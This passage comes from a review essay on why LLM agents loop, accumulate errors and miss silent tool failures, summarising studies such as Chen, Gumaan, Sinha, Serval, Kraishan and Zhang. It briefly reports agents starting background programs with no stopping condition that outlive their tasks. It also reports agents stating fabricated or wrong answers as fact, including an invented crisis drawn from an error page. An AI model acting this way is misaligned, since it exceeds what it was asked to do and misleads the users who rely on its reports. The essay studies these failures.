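The safest record for a harness to keep would state that the model made the call and give the result, without quoting the call. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this in Qwen3-8B, at another 150 points where it had looped. The model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. Keeping the call's original wording did not measurably make the model more likely to repeat it. This only partly tests whether the model copies that wording, because a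 one-line statement of the call probably contains many of the same words.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) gives indirect support for the idea that an agent repeats an action when its context hasn't changed. The model had to choose which joints of a mechanical puzzle to move, and Zenkri and Brock deliberately misreported some of the joints' positions. Moderate errors reduced looping. Loops were rarest when 40% of the reported positions were wrong, about 26% below the level with accurate reports, and became more common again beyond that. Random errors make each context slightly different, which could break a loop whether the model was copying an old action or working it out afresh.

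### Does copying matter in large models?

In Gumaan's tests, the copying term shrank with model size, from 21.7 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to 11.7 in the largest. The meaning term hardly changed, so the larger models copied less but did not make better use of the error messages. SmolLM2 was the only family tested at more than one size, so this comparison covers only three models. A line fitted to the copying term across all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. That figure ranged from 20 to 79 billion when Gumaan left out one model at a time, and Gumaan rightly declines to treat it as a prediction.

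Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about Qwen3-8B, a model several times larger than Gumaan's largest. When a note said that a call had been proposed but not run, and so gave no result, the model's rate of choosing that call stayed at 73.7%. If mentioning a call strongly encouraged the model to copy it, the rate should have risen, though it was already high.

Qwen3-8B also used its records to distinguish, to some extent, reasonable repeats from loops. At 80 points where repeating a call was reasonable because an earlier repeat had brought a new result, the model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples with the record in its context, compared with 16.5% at the looping points. A model that only copied text, or only avoided text it had already written, would not show this difference.

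*TIDE* (2026), a study of how agents improve during a run, measured loops in 17 models. Its loop ratio is the share of an agent's actions that repeat a cycle right after that cycle has brought it back to where it started. Between the 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Instruct, the ratio fell from 15.8% to 1.0% in a block-stacking puzzle and from 36.7% to 5.7% on a simulated shopping site. But it rose from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The ratio was at most 1% in all five environments for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemini 2.5 models.

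These low ratios are partly a result of success, since an agent that solves a task quickly has few failures to repeat. But success can't fully explain the low ratios on the shopping site, where the same three large models solved only 35 to 43% of tasks and still almost never looped. Size does not guarantee a low ratio, since gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 120 billion parameters, had loop ratios above 9% on the shopping site and in a set of household tasks.

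*TIDE* also compared agents with and without their history. In FrozenLake, where the model can see the whole grid at every step, several models did better without the history. Old actions can therefore interfere with a decision even when the model has all the information it needs. The comparison measured only success and speed, so it can't show whether the models were copying their old actions or were distracted by the history in general.

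Copying is probably a minor cause of loops in the leading models, but this is an inference from how rarely some large models loop and from how Qwen3-8B used its records. Gumaan tested no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters. The same test needs only a few hundred probability calculations per model, so anyone who can run a large open-weight model could settle much of the question.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, reviews two other causes that researchers have proposed for repetition in reasoning models. A model may keep choosing an easy action because the correct one is harder and seems riskier. It may also reason in circles because its attention to earlier reasoning keeps strengthening the same line of thought. Better error records might not help with either problem.

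### Do loops cause failure?

Chen and colleagues found that runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in every model where they compared the two. All the runs below used a harness that summarised the history.

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
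| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

The gap is widest in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed about four times as often when it looped. Task difficulty could explain part of this gap, because agents are more likely to fail hard tasks and also take more steps on them, which leaves more room for loops. In compressed runs of Qwen3-8B, looping actions made up 4.1% of the first five steps and 42.8% of steps 16 to 20.

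Loops can also cause failure by using up an agent's remaining steps. Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained an average of 6.5 looping actions, out of a limit of 30 turns. But when Chen and colleagues trained the model to avoid loops, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, while its success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. Similar training raised success by about 7 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These stronger models may have made better use of the steps they saved, although training can change more than the loop rate.

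### Loops in the harness

In all the loops so far, the model repeated an action. A harness can also loop when its ordinary program code keeps calling the model or a tool and nothing guarantees that it will stop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for such loops in 6,549 public projects that use language-model agents. They built a program that examines code without running it and looks for cycles that lead back to a costly action with no effective limit. It flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

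The most common type, with 17 cases, was an unlimited retry after an error. The LiteRAG project, for example, has code that asks a model for a plan and tries to convert the reply into a usable form. If the conversion fails, the code discards the error and asks again, repeating this until a conversion succeeds. This resembles the deletion of the failed attempt in Gumaan's experiment. If the request stays the same and the model uses greedy decoding, every attempt will produce the same unusable plan.

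Another 16 cases involved unlimited tool calls. In bisheng, a platform for building applications with language models, the code keeps calling the model in a loop that ends only when the model outputs no web search call. Each search makes the history longer. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a related fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the harness adds a message requesting a real output and tries again without counting the attempts.

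Many agent frameworks can limit the number of turns, but a limit on one agent's turns doesn't stop a loop that keeps restarting that agent. Suppose one agent may take at most ten turns, and a second agent checks its work and restarts it whenever the result is unsatisfactory. Each restart allows ten more turns, so the process can continue indefinitely.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but this is not an estimate of how often harnesses loop. The search covered only Python code and eight frameworks, and Hou and colleagues later confirmed seven loops that their program had missed. Reading the code also shows only that a loop could run without limit, not that it has done so. With a better model that almost always returns a valid plan, the unlimited retry in LiteRAG will rarely run more than once, so the developer may not notice that the limit is missing.

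Agents can create this kind of loop themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents responded to harmless requests by starting background programs with no stopping condition, which turned short jobs into permanent ones. Such a program keeps running without further decisions by the model, so the agent's list of actions may contain no repetition.

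## Does one error make the next more likely?

Even without starting a loop, an error can do harm by making later errors more likely. Experiments have found this effect in language models that answer without reasoning first, even very large ones, but not in the reasoning models tested. The main experiment used simple arithmetic, so it is less clear how much the effect matters in real agent work. Whether errors ruin a long run also depends on how often the agent repairs them, a factor the best-known argument on the subject leaves out.

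### The compounding argument

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, argued that language models of the usual kind are "doomed" because their errors accumulate. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used the same slide at Harvard in the 2024 version of *Objective-Driven AI*. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers, and that there is no way back. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

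$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent probability $e$ of making the answer wrong, the probability that the whole answer is correct falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. Training can make $e$ smaller but not zero, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would fix the problem.

The formula applies to agents if steps replace tokens. With a constant step accuracy $p = 1 - e$ and no recovery, an agent completes a task of $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete only 13% of 100-step tasks. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is

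$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

or about 34 steps in this example.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics, which is that progress that seems to be slowing on short tests may still be fast on long tasks. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it increases the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

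The algebra is correct, so any dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), but held that the drift away from correct answers is exponential.

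The least realistic assumption is that errors are never repaired. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then correct it. Without such corrections, an agent could make no more than one error in about 144,000 tokens if it were to complete a 100,000-token run half the time. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which would be unlikely if every wrong token were fatal.

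### Adding recovery

Suppose that a step fails with probability $e$ and that the agent repairs a failure with probability $r$. A step then leaves the run in good order if it succeeds, which has probability $1-e$, or if it fails and the agent repairs it, which has probability $er$. These add up to $1 - e(1-r)$, so the probability of completing $t$ steps is about

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^t$$

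| Steps that fail | Failures repaired | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 2% | 45% | 33% | 63 steps |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 346 steps |
| 2% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 0.2% | 0% | 82% | 346 steps |

The agent that failed 87 of 100 tasks fails 18 if it repairs 90% of its errors. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% helps as much as halving the number of errors, because either change halves the number left unrepaired. Silent errors matter because they lower the overall repair rate. If half of an agent's errors are silent, and it repairs 90% of the errors that produce a message but none of the silent ones, its overall repair rate is 45%, the case in the 45% row.

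The formula doesn't count the steps that repairs take. At a 2% error rate, a 100-step task produces two errors on average, and if each takes ten steps to repair, the run needs about 120 steps. An agent with a limit of 100 steps would then fail the task despite repairing every error. The agent can also make more errors during the extra steps, and a repair can break something else.

The formula also treats errors as unrelated, although one false belief can cause several. An agent that is wrong about which database it is using may make a bad query, misread the answer and then change the wrong record. If it fixes each error but keeps the false belief, it will make more.

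Linked errors don't always lower the success rate, however. Suppose half of an agent's runs have no errors and 4% of steps fail in the other half. The average error rate is still 2%, but without repair the agent completes 51% of 100-step tasks instead of 13%, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway.

An agent may also recover many steps after an error. Miranda proposes a model in which an agent is either on track or off track, and an agent that is off track has some chance of returning at each step. If an agent has a 2% chance of going off track at each step and a 20% chance of returning, it will be on track about 91% of the time however long it runs, so success no longer falls towards zero as tasks get longer. Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two models, since they can correct a wrong file name at any time but can't unsend an email. Miranda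 suggests checking which model better fits success rates at different task lengths, but reports no results.

### Self-conditioning

If earlier errors make later ones more likely, the error rate isn't constant and errors aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain the errors. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's value to a running total and report the result. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as an error.

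Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Models were almost perfect at looking up a value and at adding two numbers when these were tested separately. The difficulty came from doing both together while keeping track of the total.

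Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was about the same length in every version, so only the errors could explain a difference in accuracy.

Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell less in larger models, and it was nearly perfect in three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B). But as the share of inserted errors rose, accuracy fell further in every model, including these three. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its earlier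 errors. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. The copying of failed calls that Gumaan measured may have a similar cause, though the errors here were new rather than repeats of an old answer.

This is good evidence of cause and effect because Sinha and colleagues chose how many errors to insert into the history while keeping the task equally difficult. In ordinary runs, an early error might predict a later one only because the task is hard. However, the model's own errors might be less frequent than the inserted ones or look different.

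Reasoning models did not show the effect. The Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable with reasoning switched on, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the harness removed earlier reasoning from the context.

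In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. This suggests that they avoided the effect by ignoring the errors, without having to notice or repair them. That works when the model can recalculate a sum from the list of words, but it would not help an agent whose earlier mistake deleted a file.

Even when Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step, the models became less accurate as the share of errors rose. These models had not had the same training in reasoning, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. The researchers also had to supply artificial reasoning with the artificial answers, which makes the result less certain.

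Asking models to check their previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the latest total contains all the information the model needs.

Reasoning also made single replies much more reliable. Sinha and colleagues measured how many values a model could add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5, the best model they tested, reached 2,176, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If the compounding formula held within a reply, GPT-5 would make a fatal error on only about one value in 10,000. We can't tell from this result whether it also makes other errors and corrects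 them as it reasons.

This task differs greatly from real agent work. The model doesn't choose between actions or read error messages, and only one number is correct at each turn. An agent's tools give it independent evidence that something is wrong, such as a failing test, which could weaken self-conditioning. But an agent's errors can change its files and its plan as well as the text it reads.

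Sinha and colleagues made a rough check on more realistic tasks by reading another team's notes on failed agent runs and looking for cases where earlier mistakes seemed to lead to further ones. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These figures show how often errors accumulate in failed runs but not why, since an agent that misunderstands a web page will make several mistakes on it even if its own past answers have no influence.

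### Persistent errors and new ones

A wrong result can persist without making the model any less accurate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates this from other kinds of failure. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. The model had to number each record, copy its code, add two numbers and say whether the same code had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

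Without interference, the model numbered all 8,000 records on each machine correctly. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's answers, somewhere after step 100. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When a message before each later record gave the correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

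Each of the later numbers was wrong, yet the model had correctly added one each time, so those steps would count as correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used. One error therefore produced a long series of wrong results without raising the rate of new errors. This persistence isn't surprising, since the task requires the model to carry the previous number forward. In an agent, such a series is at least as dangerous as a higher rate of new errors, because every later step looks consistent with the one before.

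Other text in the context can also cause errors. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine. Without that text, no run had failed. In a shorter test of 200 steps, the numbering went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone and in none when an exact reminder of the count followed the text. Filler of the same length as the reminder did not help (19 of 20 runs failed). A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered for a while and then failed again, and five never recovered. Ordinary program code can supply the correct count, but no such source exists for most of an agent's beliefs.

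Serval's ledger also shows that an error rate can rise for a reason other than earlier errors. On one machine, mistakes in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, counting each run only until its first such mistake. The task had become harder, because the model had more codes to remember and some repeats came 150 or 300 steps after the original. The model missed codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps no more often than before, with 7 of 120 missed before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The overall rate still rose among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385. Self-conditioning can't explain that rise, although it is based on only eight mistakes.

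### Retrying after a failed attempt

An agent that fails a whole task can try again, either from a clean start or with the failed attempt still in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model of the second case, called the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. Each attempt is a chain of $T$ tool calls, and one failed call ends the attempt, as in the compounding argument. A call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in the first attempt and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ in all later ones, because they contain the failure. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ the first time and $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$ after that. The probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

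$$P_K = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applied this to scores that the company Verdent published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and all problems equally hard, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model matches the observed 81.2% if attempts after a failure succeed 11.3% of the time. If each attempt takes eight calls, a call then fails 23.9% of the time after a failed attempt, about seven times the 3.4% rate in a first attempt.

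The close fit is not evidence for the model, because Yang calculated the 11.3% from the same score that the model reproduces. Verdent also described its runs only as consecutive attempts on the same issue, which Yang takes to mean that later attempts had access to earlier ones.

Differences in difficulty between problems explain Verdent's scores equally well. Suppose Verdent solves 81.2% of the problems on 93.7% of attempts and can never solve the rest. It would then solve 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three, even if failed attempts had no effect on later ones. In Yang's comparison, the coding agent USEagent solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts, below the 86.7% predicted for independent attempts. OpenHands solved 26.8% in one attempt and 44.1% within five, below the predicted 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to difficulty, since the fresh attempts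 could not see earlier failures. The gaps are about twice as large as the one in Verdent's scores.

Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. Within the model this follows directly from assuming that $\varepsilon_1$ is higher than $\varepsilon_0$. It leaves out anything useful that the agent could learn from a failed attempt, such as which file does not contain the fault. It also assumes that a clean start gives the agent a fresh chance, whereas Gumaan found that deleting a failed call often led a small model to make the same call again. Gumaan's conclusion is narrower: the context should differ after a failure, but not by containing the failed call. (Yang also derives a best number of calls per attempt for a fixed budget, but the proof has a sign error. Under Yang's own approximation, the formula gives the worst number.)

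A direct test would have the same agent retry each failed problem twice, once with the failed attempt still in its context and once with it removed. Comparing the two retries on each problem would control for difficulty.

### What a constant failure rate shows

Serval notes that even a constant error rate lowers the success rate on longer tasks, because more steps mean more chances to fail. A falling success rate therefore doesn't show that one error makes the next more likely. The useful measure is the failure rate at each step among runs that have not yet failed. This rate should rise if errors make further errors more likely within a run and the agent can't repair the damage.

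Suppose instead that the failure rate stays constant at 0.2% per step. This would suggest that the agent doesn't deteriorate over the run, but it wouldn't show whether the agent recovers from errors. As the table of repair rates shows, an agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors has the same success rate at every run length as one that makes errors on 0.2% of steps and repairs none. A constant failure rate determines only the product $e(1-r)$, where $e$ is the error rate per step and $r$ is the fraction of errors repaired, so concluding from it that agents never recover requires assuming $r = 0$.

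Differences in task difficulty can also hide a rise in the failure rate within each run. Suppose that half of all runs involve an easy task with a 0.2% failure rate per step and half involve a hard one with a 5% rate. The average rate starts at 2.6% but falls to about 0.6% after 50 steps because most of the hard runs have already failed, even though no agent has become more reliable. If the failure rate within each run were rising at the same time, the overall rate could look constant.

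Data on tasks of different lengths are even harder to interpret. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a two-hour task may have harder steps than a ten-minute one, as well as more steps. An agent could therefore fail at a constant rate per minute of human work even if its failure rate per step varies.

To estimate recovery, researchers need to count errors and repairs separately within each run, as Duan and colleagues did. Researchers can also insert a known error and follow what the agent does next, so they know when it occurred.

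## Do agents notice errors that no message reports?

Agents notice most errors that come with a message but miss many that produce a wrong but plausible result. In the most detailed experiment, agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value that looked normal. In a stricter test, newer models noticed only 21 to 34% of errors that no message reported. Even when agents notice an error, they often fail to fix it.

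### Noticing, acting and recovering

Kraishan placed a layer of program code between the agents and their tools, which were simulated services for files, share trading, travel booking, messaging and similar work. There were 24 tasks, in which a user typically made five requests in a row. In each trial, the layer either left the tools alone or caused one fault, usually within the first few actions:

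- Timeout: the tool reports that it ran out of time.
- Missing tool: the tool reports that it is no longer available.
- Renamed parameter: the tool rejects the call because it doesn't recognise the name of an argument.
- Wrong value: the call works, but the layer alters the result, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

The first three errors are reported and the fourth is silent. The agent read a wrong value, but the data behind the tool stayed correct.

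Six models attempted each task twice under each of the five conditions, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan left out the trials in which the fault never occurred because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and analysed the other 1,694.

An agent counted as noticing if another language model judged that it had treated the result as a problem. The judging model was shown the call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but wasn't told whether there had been a fault. Its judgment matched a human's on 86% of the trials that both judged. An agent counted as acting if it changed its next action, and as recovering if the data in the simulated services ended up exactly as in a fault-free run by the same model.

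| Fault | Noticed | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The three reported errors call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message itself. The rate for wrong values is less certain because, with only 24 tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 71%. Some wrong values may also have been impossible to detect. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is visibly wrong, but if an account balance is 30% too low, the agent may have nothing to compare it with.

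The 26.8% in the first row is the false alarm rate, which is how often the agent reported a problem when the call had worked. The other rates have to be compared with it, because an agent that reported a problem after every call would catch 100% of errors. Compared with calls that worked, agents were 64.5 percentage points more likely to report a problem after an error that produced a message, but only 32 points more likely after a silent error.

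False alarms also limit how useful an agent's warnings are. If 1 in 20 tool results were silently wrong, 1,000 results would include 50 wrong ones. An agent with these rates would flag about 29 of those and about 255 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one warning in ten would point to a real error.

### What the recovery rates measure

Model output is partly random, so even two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended with identical data only 63.3% of the time (first row). That is the baseline for recovery, so a recovery rate of 60% is close to normal. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

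Kraishan's explanation is that no retry can bring back a missing tool. But Kraishan also says that each fault happened once and later calls behaved normally, so it is unclear whether the tool stayed unavailable. If it came back, agents may have failed simply because they believed the message and never tried the tool again.

The high recovery rate for wrong values is a poor measure of the harm they do. If an agent reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the user, the data in the simulated bank is still correct, so the run counts as recovered.

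Noticing a fault made little measurable difference to whether agents recovered. They recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. This comparison is misleading because agents noticed wrong values least often, and wrong values rarely changed the final data. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. When Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be due to chance.

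### Reasoning models

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family. The table combines all four faults.

| Pair | Noticed (reasoning / ordinary) | Changed next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
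| Qwen3, thinking and instruct | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Across the pairs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they did not recover more often. The Qwen pair accounts for much of this. It is the only pair with a clear difference in how often the models changed their next action, and the Claude pair's difference in noticing faults disappeared in one of Kraishan's two analyses. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

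The lower rate of noticing may partly reflect how Kraishan measured it. The judge went by what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model might notice a fault while reasoning and act on it without mentioning it, which would lower its measured rate of noticing and raise its rate of acting. A higher rate of acting isn't always better, because a timeout often calls for a plain retry, and after a wrong value, an agent that suspects nothing will normally move on to a different action anyway.

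Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that writing out their reasoning led agents to admit more often that they had no answer, but didn't help them complete more tasks. They caused faults in tools that worked on real files and databases, then checked the final answers of four models: two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of runs that ended in a wrong answer stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%.

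This fits Kraishan's finding that reasoning did not improve recovery. The two studies differ on whether reasoning makes agents more alert. Kaynar and colleagues' test is more direct because it compares the same models with and without written reasoning and doesn't depend on what the models write about a result.

### When the answer depends on the wrong value

Kaynar and colleagues also found that incomplete results were the most dangerous. In one task, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported $32,000 instead of $48,750. It had added the numbers correctly, but there was no error message to show that rows were missing. Agents gave wrong answers in 38.3% of runs with incomplete results. When they were denied access to a file, they gave wrong answers in only 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%.

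Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on tasks from online shopping platforms. They cut recordings of normal runs at a chosen point and let the agent continue from there. The last tool result before the cut was correct, plausible but wrong, or an obvious failure. Agents could fix every error by calling the tool again, which would return the correct value.

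| Result in the history | Noticed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 72–83% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |
| Obvious failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |

Zhang and colleagues found that silent errors roughly halved the success rate, whereas Kraishan found almost no effect on recovery. The results probably differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks whose answer depended on the altered value and then graded the answer. Their rates of noticing are lower partly because an agent had to identify the problem and act on it. The agents also took over a history they hadn't produced, which may have made them less suspicious of it.

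Agents also failed at each later step. When agents noticed a silent error, they completed 66% of tasks if they called the tool again and 39% if they didn't. Some agents retrieved usable evidence and then lost it, for example by replacing a retrieved topic with one of their own.

Agents also noticed some types of error more often than others: 34% of shifted numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. A wrong category can look normal on its own. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a tool lists "blockchain" as a user's interest because a football video mentioned it, and only the user's viewing history shows that the label is wrong.

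*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared reported and silent errors that a single retry would fix. Nine models, all warned that tools might fail, recovered from about 81% of the reported errors and 28% of the silent ones. A retry fixed both kinds, so the difference came from recognising that one was needed. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an increase of 18 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks but only 5 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to establish a general rule.

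Such errors also occur when no experimenter causes them. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in the connections between agents and 15 scientific tools, most commonly missing data. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that ran around the clock. In one, the system saved an error page as news, and the model turned it into an analysis of an invented crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the automatic tests mostly showed no problem. Wu studied only failures that had gone undetected for a time, so automatic tests probably do better overall.

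### Telling agents to check

Telling agents to check their results helped them notice errors in one study but not in another. Kraishan prompted both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of silent errors with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Zhang and colleagues made three models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors, but success improved only modestly, and not at all in Claude Opus 4.8.

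Other warnings have worked better. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) found in *Tools Fail* that a short warning helped models spot a faulty calculator's mistakes, though the models only had to accept or reject a single result. When Zhu and colleagues used a longer prompt that warned of tool failures and described ways to recover, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with a temporary silent error rose from 7% to 43%.

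Whether a warning helps probably depends on whether the error is visible in the result. Some of the faults Zhu and colleagues studied were visible, such as a price that wasn't a positive number, but an incomplete list doesn't show that anything is missing. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool, wrong answers became rarer overall but not after incomplete results (38% without the instruction and 40% with it). The agents had obtained those numbers from a tool, so the instruction gave them no reason to withhold them.

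### An out-of-date price

Suppose an agent at a furniture shop has to send a customer a fixed quote for 40 chairs. It searches for the supplier's price, finds $180 per chair and bases the quote on that. But the search tool has returned a stored copy of last year's page, and the price is now $240. If the customer accepts, the chairs will cost the shop $2,400 more than planned.

Most simple checks would miss the outdated price because it is a positive number in the right currency and of a reasonable size. Asking the agent whether $180 looks right won't help either, because it looked right a year ago. Repeating the search would probably return the same stored page. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their tests because an agent can't recognise one without evidence that has a date or comes from an earlier time.

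If the result includes the date on which the tool last updated the page, the agent can compare that date with today's to check whether the price is current. The age of the whole store doesn't matter because, as *ChurnBench* (2026) points out, an entry that the system refreshes daily is about a day old whether the store has existed for one day or 28. If the result has no date, the agent has to get the price from a second source, such as the supplier's current price list.

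The second check takes one more tool call. Suppose it costs 5 cents and always catches the error. It is worth making if

$$qL > c$$

where $q$ is the probability that the price is out of date, $L$ is the resulting loss and $c$ is the cost of the check. With a loss of $2,400, the check pays for itself if more than one quote in 48,000 has such an error. If one in 100 does, it saves an average of $24 per quote.

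Checking every result this way would be wasteful, since it would roughly double the number of calls and most results have no serious consequences. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes the same trade-off in agents that don't track time, which may rely on old information or make needless calls to refresh information that hasn't changed. A sensible compromise is to check just before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending the quote.

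Ordinary program code can check every result more cheaply than a second model can, but it catches fewer kinds of error. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that learns rules from normal results, for example that a price is always positive, and warns the agent when a result breaks one. The program added 7% to the cost of running the agent, while a second model that reviewed each call before it ran added 498%. The program caught 79.6% of the silent errors in a standard test but only about 46% of those modelled on real incidents, and a rule that prices must be positive would not flag the $180.

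The program also wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results. If these false alarms were independent, about half of all runs with 50 tool results would contain at least one. They can be harmful. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, the agent failed five tasks only with the program, though it also failed five only without it.

### Steps that nothing prompts

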